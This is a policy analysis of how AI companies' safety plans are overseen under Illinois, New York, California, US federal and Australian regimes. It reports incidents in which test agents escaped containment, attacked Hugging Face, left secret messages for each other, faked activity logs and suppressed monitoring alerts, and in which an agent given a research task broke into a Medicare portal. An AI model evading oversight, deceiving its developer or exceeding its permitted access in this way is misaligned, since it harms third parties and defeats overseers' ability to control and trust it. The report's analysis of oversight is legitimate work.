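### The case against, and what an office does better

The main weakness of a compliance audit is that it judges a developer against its own plan, so a developer with a vague plan could pass every year. Mandatory audits may even give developers more reason to write vague plans. A careful auditor won't want to certify a promise that nobody can check and may ask for clearer wording, but it has no power to require it.

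When METR reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report, by contrast, it examined whether the company had reached the right conclusion about the automated research threshold. An auditor who only checked whether Anthropic had followed its procedures could have approved the same report without raising that question. DIGIT could ask questions like METR's because it isn't confined to checking a company against its own promises, at least when it decides what to ask for or what rules to write.

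The other serious objection is that auditors depend on the companies they audit for income. Few companies count as large frontier developers, so an auditing firm that specialised in them might have only five or six possible clients. If one of six equal clients left after a harsh report, the firm would lose about 17% of its income. Screening can exclude an auditor who owns shares in the company or helped design its tests, but the remaining auditors would still want to be hired again next year. By contrast, companies can't dismiss DIGIT, and they owe their fees whatever it concludes.

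The governor can change DIGIT's priorities, the legislature can cut its budget, and companies can hire away its best people at salaries the state can't match. DIGIT also starts with less information than an auditor, who would normally see a company's internal records.

The two states' approaches would work better together, though neither state has combined them. A state could collect fees from all large developers, as New York does, and use them to pay auditors whom it assigned to each company. The auditors would see the company's records without depending on it for their next contract, and the oversight office could judge whether the safety plan was worth following. This would cost more, and the state would need staff capable of choosing good auditors. But auditors' dependence on a handful of clients seems a bigger problem than the expense, given the size of the companies.

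Both approaches may also be slow. Anthropic revised its policy so often in 2026 that a yearly auditor would have had to check each decision against the version in force at the time. OpenAI's cyber rating went from High to Critical in well under a year, so an annual audit could easily arrive after the release it should have informed. DIGIT could act sooner, but neither law requires a company to wait for approval before releasing a model.

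Neither arrangement has produced results yet. DIGIT can start receiving mandatory incident reports on 1 January 2027, and its first annual report is due from 1 January 2028. That report must anonymise and aggregate incidents, so it may contain little about any one company's plan. The first Illinois audits could produce findings on individual companies during 2028. They may cover only a short period, because Illinois starts requiring plans on the same day it starts requiring audits of them. The state's first annual report on incidents and model safety is due by 1 January 2029, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026).

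## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the lawsuit that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had published its safety plan for California two months earlier, and SB 53 required the company to follow it. The attack is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer losing control of its models while legally bound by a safety plan.

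### The attack

The agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers on 20 July and announced this the next day.

OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable prerelease model". The company had been measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and had made them less likely to refuse. Testing models this way makes sense because a model that refuses to hack can look less dangerous than it is. But it also makes safety tests some of the riskiest things a company does with a model, because the test environment has to provide the protection that filters give in a released product.

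Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to describing the models as "rogue" or out of human control. She argued that OpenAI gave them a task and the access to carry it out, and that the fault lay in how it rewarded them. She may well be right about the cause, since the models were trying to do well on the test. For a safety plan, though, why the models acted as they did matters less than whether OpenAI could contain them.

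### What OpenAI had promised about its tests

OpenAI's plan for California, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers loss of control but mostly promises "appropriate" safeguards.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is more specific, but it clearly requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI first said it could not rule out a Critical model on 7 August, 25 days after the attack ended. Its agents therefore broke into another company before its framework clearly required safeguards during development.

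This suggests a general weakness in capability thresholds. They measure what a model can do, but the danger during a test also depends on how well the company contains the model. A model rated High, with its refusals reduced and weak containment, could be more dangerous than a properly isolated model rated Critical.

OpenAI seems to have promised more in its other public statements. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight. He also cites the company's assurances about robust monitoring and secure research environments.

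Some of OpenAI's admissions after the attack support him. The company conceded that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and promised tighter controls on agents and more isolated test environments.

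Still, these admissions don't prove that OpenAI knowingly misled anyone, because a company can sincerely believe its test environment is secure and be wrong. Much depends on what OpenAI knew before 11 July, and outsiders have learned little about that so far.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, access to investigate the attack, and the two published their findings in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using, and 700 joined the attack. The agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

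The investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

The researchers could therefore describe in some detail what the agents did, but could not establish whether OpenAI had followed its plan. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI in the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, thought they did a good job within these limits. But he complained that the report barely discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

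OpenAI deserves some credit for letting the researchers in, because SB 53 did not require it to. But a company that invites its own investigators can decide what they may ask. A compliance auditor like those Illinois will require from 2028 could ask for the alerts from May, find out who read them, and compare the response with the company's plan, but in California nobody had that job.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the attack

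If the attack had counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office, told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

He was almost certainly right about three of the four kinds of incident in the law. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured, and the third kind counts only if a catastrophe causes harm. Nothing in the public accounts is close to a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

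The fourth kind is harder to dismiss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and nobody has to be hurt. Agents that fake their activity logs seem to fit that description. The law adds two conditions:

- the deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior"
- it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk

The exception in the first condition covers only evaluations designed to make agents deceive the developer, although Mission Local summarises it as covering all evaluations. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking skills, so the exception shouldn't apply unless OpenAI also designed the test to make agents deceive it.

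The second condition is more debatable. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack and hid their tracks, which arguably shows a higher risk of a catastrophe. The Office could reply that a break-in at one AI platform still falls far short of 50 deaths. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. There is no sign that the Office has since reconsidered.

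Legislators had deliberately narrowed the definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes they made to satisfy the bill's opponents. One change cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. Without that limit, OpenAI would quite possibly have had to report the attack as a loss of control.

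State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener had an obvious interest in saying so, especially as he was running for Congress. But SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, so an auditor might have examined OpenAI's test environment before the attack. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, called in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

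California would not have learned of this attack much sooner if OpenAI had been required to report it, because OpenAI announced it two weeks before the report would have been due. A reporting requirement would matter more for incidents that companies don't disclose. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover that incident either.

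Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. Legislators need evidence about incidents like this one, in which hundreds of agents escaped a test and attacked another company, but the law let OpenAI decide whether they received it.

The European deadline was probably tighter. If the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI had until 25 July, five days after learning that its models were involved, to report it to the AI Office. News coverage of the case gives no date for such a report.

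### From an investigation to a lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by then a federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was also becoming public.

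On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, even though California has a large financial interest in the AI industry. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He also claims that the company failed to follow its internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

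In the complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to targets beyond Hugging Face, including code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information. He alleges that, in another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

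No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

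Other companies have had similar incidents. According to NPR, Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, and Pusateri's phrase "every major AI lab" would include Google. This makes Bonta's explanation of the attack, a culture peculiar to OpenAI, less likely. But it doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were good enough, since the whole industry may have been careless.

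### The claim of more than 80 losses of control

Bonta claims that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta presented the suit as being about cybersecurity incidents, and he has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That number is hard to interpret. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, such as an agent opening a website it wasn't supposed to visit. The total also depends on how OpenAI defines a loss of control, and a company that searches its logs more carefully will find more cases.

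Bonta says he can't describe the cases more fully because OpenAI has obstructed his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

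The court may have to settle this dispute before it can decide much else. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine OpenAI's security failures or its response to them, so the company's internal records are the best evidence of what it knew. If Bonta obtains them, he may be able to show that employees recognised the danger in May or June and carried on. The records could also show that employees took reasonable precautions but misjudged a new kind of problem.

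### Why the choice of law matters

Bonta brought the case under two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. The complaint's caption and opening allegations don't cite SB 53, and neither do the main news reports.

SB 53 could still play a part. Lecher (2026) explains in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that are unfair, unlawful or fraudulent. The "unlawful" part allows the state to rely on a violation of another law, so Bonta could argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 by departing from its published plan, though he can also win without that argument. His claim about internal policies would fit the argument if those policies were part of the plan.

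The general laws make his case easier than SB 53 does. To show that OpenAI departed from its plan under SB 53, he would need to find a specific promise that it broke, and a promise of "appropriate" safeguards is hard to prove broken. To use SB 53's ban on misleading statements, he would probably have to connect OpenAI's assurances to catastrophic risk or to the plan itself. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can rely on any misleading assurance to customers or the public, including one that OpenAI never put in a safety plan.

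The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. As International Business Times UK summarises it, Bonta argues that the benefits of unsafe tests don't justify putting so many people and organisations at risk. OpenAI could answer that the attack harmed particular organisations, not a whole community, and that tests of dangerous abilities protect the public by revealing those abilities before release. The court would then have to decide how safe a test must be, and SB 53 provides no technical standard to guide it.

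The remedies differ too. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's limit of $1 million. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he also wants an order forcing OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

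The maximum penalty depends on how the court counts violations. With two named defendants, each violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $400,000, less than the limit for a single violation of SB 53. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $5 billion. The order to change its testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than a $400,000 penalty.

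A victory based only on the general laws would leave open the main questions about SB 53: how specific a plan has to be, and whether a court would enforce a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. A defeat on those laws would leave SB 53 intact, because the court wouldn't have ruled on it.

The case could also affect what companies are willing to promise. The claim about misleading statements gives them a reason to say less about safety, as SB 53 does by making their plans binding. But under the nuisance claim, a company that had promised nothing could still be liable for a dangerous test. If courts accept that argument, a vague plan would offer much less protection.

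### What each layer caught, and when

| Date (2026) | Who | What they found or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI | Detected irregular activity by its agents |
| 11–16 July | Hugging Face | Detected, contained and disclosed the attack |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI | Identified its own agents and announced this |
| 10 August | California's Office of Emergency Services | Said the attack was below the reporting threshold |
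| 24 August | EU AI Office | Sent its first formal requests for information about security |
| Late August | METR and Redwood | Published findings on the agents' behaviour |
| September | California's Attorney General | Opened an investigation and served a subpoena |
| 16 November | California's Attorney General | Sued OpenAI, 18 weeks after the attack ended |

Hugging Face, the target of the attack, was the first organisation to stop the agents. OpenAI had the earliest warning, in May, but there is no public evidence that its safety plan led it to pause the tests or check whether the agents had escaped. California's reporting law did not bring any of the incidents to light, and the state's Attorney General learned of the about 80 other cases only by investigating.

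OpenAI was also the only party on this list that could have prevented the attack. State officials had no duty to inspect its test environment and no report that would have given them a reason to look. A safety plan could have helped if it had specified which warning signs require stopping a test and who is responsible for stopping it. Under SB 53, companies must describe how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight, but they don't have to include either of those details.

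## The US federal government: voluntary commitments and proposed laws

No federal agency is responsible for reviewing AI companies' safety plans, and no federal law requires a company to write one. The national AI strategy, *Winning the Race* (2025), mainly sets out tasks for government agencies. The administration deals with frontier developers mostly through two voluntary arrangements: a programme for testing models before release, which President Trump created in June 2026, and an agreement that six companies signed in September, after the attack on Hugging Face.

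### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement. Some accounts call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and others the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the full title, which includes both names. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to adopt "Super Intelligence" as the administration's new term for AI.

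The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company should have four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
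- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later.

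The clause on hacking clearly responds to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The accord also covers training, which may fall outside the EU's AI Act. But the four layers don't include publishing a safety plan, setting capability thresholds or reporting incidents to anyone outside the company. In 2023, seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer*. Amazon and Microsoft made that promise but didn't sign the 2026 accord, although Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting.

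It would also be hard to show that a company had broken the accord. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official who negotiated agreements for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord's signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The former official objects that a government lawyer would strike out those words because nobody can prove them false.

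The signatories add near the end that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is a promise, though its content is loose.

### Who checks the companies

The White House has since made the promise more concrete. In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On 3 December, members of the task force met the signatories and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

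- by 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces how it will introduce the controls
- by 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for the controls and "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance with the accord

The auditor may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The White House could have avoided this by swapping the two dates.

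Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. One auditor could spend weeks trying to break out of a company's test environment while another only reads its monitoring procedures, and both could report that the controls work as intended. The auditors would report to the board committee, not to Clayton's task force.

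The accord specifies no penalty for a breach. When a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump called it "morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). He has also said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but hasn't explained what it could do.

### Testing models before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It had completed more than 40 assessments by the spring, some on unreleased models, and all five major US developers were taking part, according to The State of Brand, a secondary source. CAISI can tell a developer what it found but cannot block a release.

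Trump expanded federal testing with an executive order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also calls for classified benchmarks. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the order's main mechanism as a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release. On his first day in office in 2025, Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

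Under the June order, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. Those partners get early access so they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says a draft in May allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14. The final order also added the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees CAISI, to the officials involved in consultations.

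A 30-day review is long compared with how quickly developers now make decisions. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so a full review would have had to start by 4 August. OpenAI didn't announce until 7 August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. Government testers would have had to start before they knew what the company's own tests had found. That isn't necessarily bad, because they would be less likely to copy the company's conclusions.

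The administration is keeping the details of its testing framework private. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the framework addresses cybersecurity risks and that officials discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing Politico, it adds that the review would cover only the top products of US developers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the large developers at the White House in early August to clear up confusion about the rules, and that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy.

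Semafor's columnist offers a partial defence, arguing that the government has little to hide yet because the science of testing models is immature. He thinks the arrangement mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, and that the government would want to keep that work private anyway. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs the framework to write good laws, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews.

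The government and developers could both get most of what they want if the government published which models it reviews, how long a review lasts and what happens after a bad result, but kept the test questions secret. Developers could then plan for the review without being able to train a model to pass it.

Even a good cybersecurity test wouldn't show whether a company had followed its safety plan. A model could do well on the federal test even if its developer had skipped the biological weapons tests it promised in California.

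### The case for self-policing

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the industry accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) also sees it as, in many ways, a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation.

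The best argument for voluntary commitments is probably speed. The companies agreed to outside audits in September and may have auditors by the end of the year, while large developers in Illinois don't have to start theirs until 2028. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard within weeks if it turns out to be wrong. They know more about their models than any agency does, which is also why legislators let them write their own safety plans.

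This supports letting companies design the controls, but it is a much weaker reason to let them choose who checks the controls and decide what to do about a bad report. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

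Companies' record of keeping earlier promises is mixed at best. Several developers were slow to give the UK government the access they had promised at Bletchley, and Anthropic dropped its best-known pledge in February. A company may be sincere when it signs and still find the promise too burdensome to keep once a competitor catches up.

### Power without rules

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about what the government might do to AI companies than about companies escaping oversight. It points out that nobody has specified which agency should judge whether companies keep their commitments, or what would count as breaking them. The executive branch also has no fixed criteria for acting against a model, no duty to publish its reasons and no appeal process.

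The government can still pressure companies. According to Cato, the administration imposed export controls on a leading AI company earlier this year with little or no justification. Emil Michael, the vice chair of Clayton's task force, has said the administration would probably do so again to a company that doesn't "cooperate". Cato fears that a president could use such powers to punish a company for its model's political views and claim safety was the reason.

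A developer could therefore break the accord without consequences if the White House liked the company, or face severe restrictions without having broken anything. Wheeler and Cato have opposite worries, but a law could address both by specifying what companies must do, who decides whether they have done it, and what the government must prove before it intervenes.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

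The closest thing to federal enforcement so far is an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Cato, citing press reports, describes the inquiry as an investigation of OpenAI over the loss of control that led to the Hugging Face attack.

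The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive business practices without a new AI law, because Section 5 of the FTC Act already prohibits them. Tech Policy Press argued after the 2023 commitments that this lets the FTC hold companies to their public pledges, and that the testing the companies had promised would generate documents the FTC could use as evidence.

The same argument applies to the accord. The FTC could easily pursue a company that falsely claimed in January to have hired an independent auditor. Showing that a company had deceived anyone about its "robust" controls would be much harder. The December dates therefore help the FTC more than the original text does.

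The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Its data security orders have often lasted 20 years and required regular outside assessments. A similar order against an AI developer could amount to a long-term federal audit of that company without any new law, but it would come only after something had gone wrong and wouldn't apply to its competitors.

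### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would make safety plans mandatory nationwide. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft based on a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. The bill would cover developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would close a gap in California's law by covering companies that raise billions but sell little.

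Developers would write and publish their own safety plans, test their models for serious risks, publish a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the department. In an ordinary audit, by contrast, a bad finding goes first to the company that paid for the audit.

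Commerce could also try to stop a model, but only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

The court requirement addresses much of Cato's criticism, since the government would have to state its reasons and a judge would test them. But the standard is demanding, and Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on this scale. Commerce could act before the harm occurred, but it would have to prove the risk. Before the Hugging Face attack, it would have been difficult to convince a judge that OpenAI's test environment put 50 lives at risk.

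The power to go to court also applies only to dangerous models. If a company's plan promised just "appropriate" tests, an evaluator could criticise it, but Commerce couldn't use that power to make the company rewrite it. Registration might keep out unqualified evaluators, but if developers chose and paid their evaluators, the evaluators would have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Illinois.

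Anthropic has an interest in a law it drafted, particularly one that would replace several state laws. That isn't a reason to reject the bill, which would constrain Anthropic more than the accord does. But Congress should look carefully at the high standard the bill sets for stopping a model.

### Other proposals in Congress

Another proposal, the November 2026 paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, calls for a common hazard scale and resident examiners. Companies would no longer choose their own thresholds, so "High" would mean the same thing at every developer. The resident examiners would resemble the on-site safety teams that Hungary has proposed for the EU. Their ability to enforce the plan would depend on the powers Congress gave them.

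Lawmakers and companies have put forward several competing federal plans:

- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote a bipartisan discussion draft, the Office of Representative Trahan's *The Great American AI Act*.
- OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, which Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analyses provision by provision.
- Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a frontier AI framework.
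- Senate bill S. 3952, whose text is on GovInfo, has a section on voluntary standards and evaluation tools, so it would build on the present approach.

According to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, the bipartisan proposals include independent audits, incident reporting, evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November, and the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still being revised in early December.

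The new Congress that meets in January 2027 may be more eager to regulate. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill would have to survive a veto by President Trump, who wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. House Speaker Mike Johnson has also called for voluntary commitments. A bill that Trump is willing to sign, perhaps because it also overrides state laws, seems more likely to pass than a strict one.

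### The attempt to override state laws

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, and an agency can sometimes do so through a regulation that Congress has authorised. A president can't preempt state laws simply by signing an order.

Trump's order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore works indirectly. It told:

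- the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court
- the Commerce Department to identify state laws that it considers too burdensome, and to make those states ineligible for some broadband funding
- the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws
- the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs

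The FCC's role could matter most for safety plans, since state laws on frontier AI consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties. But Congress created the FCC to regulate communications, and it is doubtful that this authority extends to AI models. The Justice Department could also argue that making a company publish its plan violates the company's right to free speech, but a court would have to agree before the state law lost its force.

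Trump's order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published in March 2026. Congress has not enacted it, so the state laws remain valid unless a court strikes them down. Companies still have to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws that take effect on 1 January.

Supporters of preemption want one set of rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework will help only if it overrides state laws, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. For safety plans, the cost is probably modest at the moment, because the three states require plans on the same ten topics and only a few companies have to write them.

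Congress could set a minimum standard and let states go further, or it could set the only standard allowed. If it overrides state laws, the effect depends largely on what replaces them. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but would replace them with national duties. If Congress overrode the same laws and left only the accord, companies would no longer have to publish a safety plan anywhere in the United States. State attorneys general might still be able to sue under general laws, as California's did in November, unless Congress blocked those claims too.

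## Australia and South Korea: national strategies joined to company plans

Australia began with a broad national strategy and is now adding duties for frontier developers, partly because an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. South Korea put its national strategy, rules for particular industries and duties for developers into one statute.

### What Australia's national plan left to existing law

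In September 2024, the Australian Government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, which would also have applied to advanced general-purpose models. It did not go ahead with them in its National AI Plan, released in December 2025. Instead, it chose to rely on existing laws, most of which apply whatever technology a company uses, and left each regulator to deal with AI in its own field.

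The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, promises government support for regulators and police in dealing with crimes that use AI. The government says it is considering preventive measures for some specific harms, such as child abuse material. It also accepts that AI will probably worsen existing national security risks and create new ones, and cites its general crisis management framework as part of its preparation.

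The plan did not legally require frontier developers to write safety plans, let outsiders test their models or report incidents. It relied on a new Australian AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding, to test models and advise the government. The Institute could ask developers for access but couldn't require them to give it.

Experts had pointed out this gap before the plan came out. In EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release for a survey of 64 experts, lead author Greg Sadler accepted that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aircraft, but said nobody was in charge of the risks from general-purpose models. The experts' top priority was models that could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. 42% of them expected that, without effective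 regulation, such misuse would kill more than 1,000 Australians a year or cost over $20 billion. Those numbers are guesses, but Sadler was right that no regulator was responsible for the risks from general-purpose models.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government agency Services Australia runs the portal, which researchers use to look up aggregate data.

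OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary research task: finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products.

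Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages the government gave parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare portal. It found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

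OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the agent's contact with three other government websites, including the Institute's, appeared "entirely normal". That is hard to accept in the case of the Institute's website because, according to the later documents, the agent had tried to get data that wasn't public.

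The Hugging Face attack began about three weeks later, during a test of hacking skills, whereas the Medicare agent was only supposed to look something up. A company that keeps its strictest controls for cyber tests could easily miss a case like the Medicare one, because nobody running the task would have expected a break-in.

### Eighty-three days without a warning

OpenAI discovered the breach when it reviewed billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company then took another 29 days to tell Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts".

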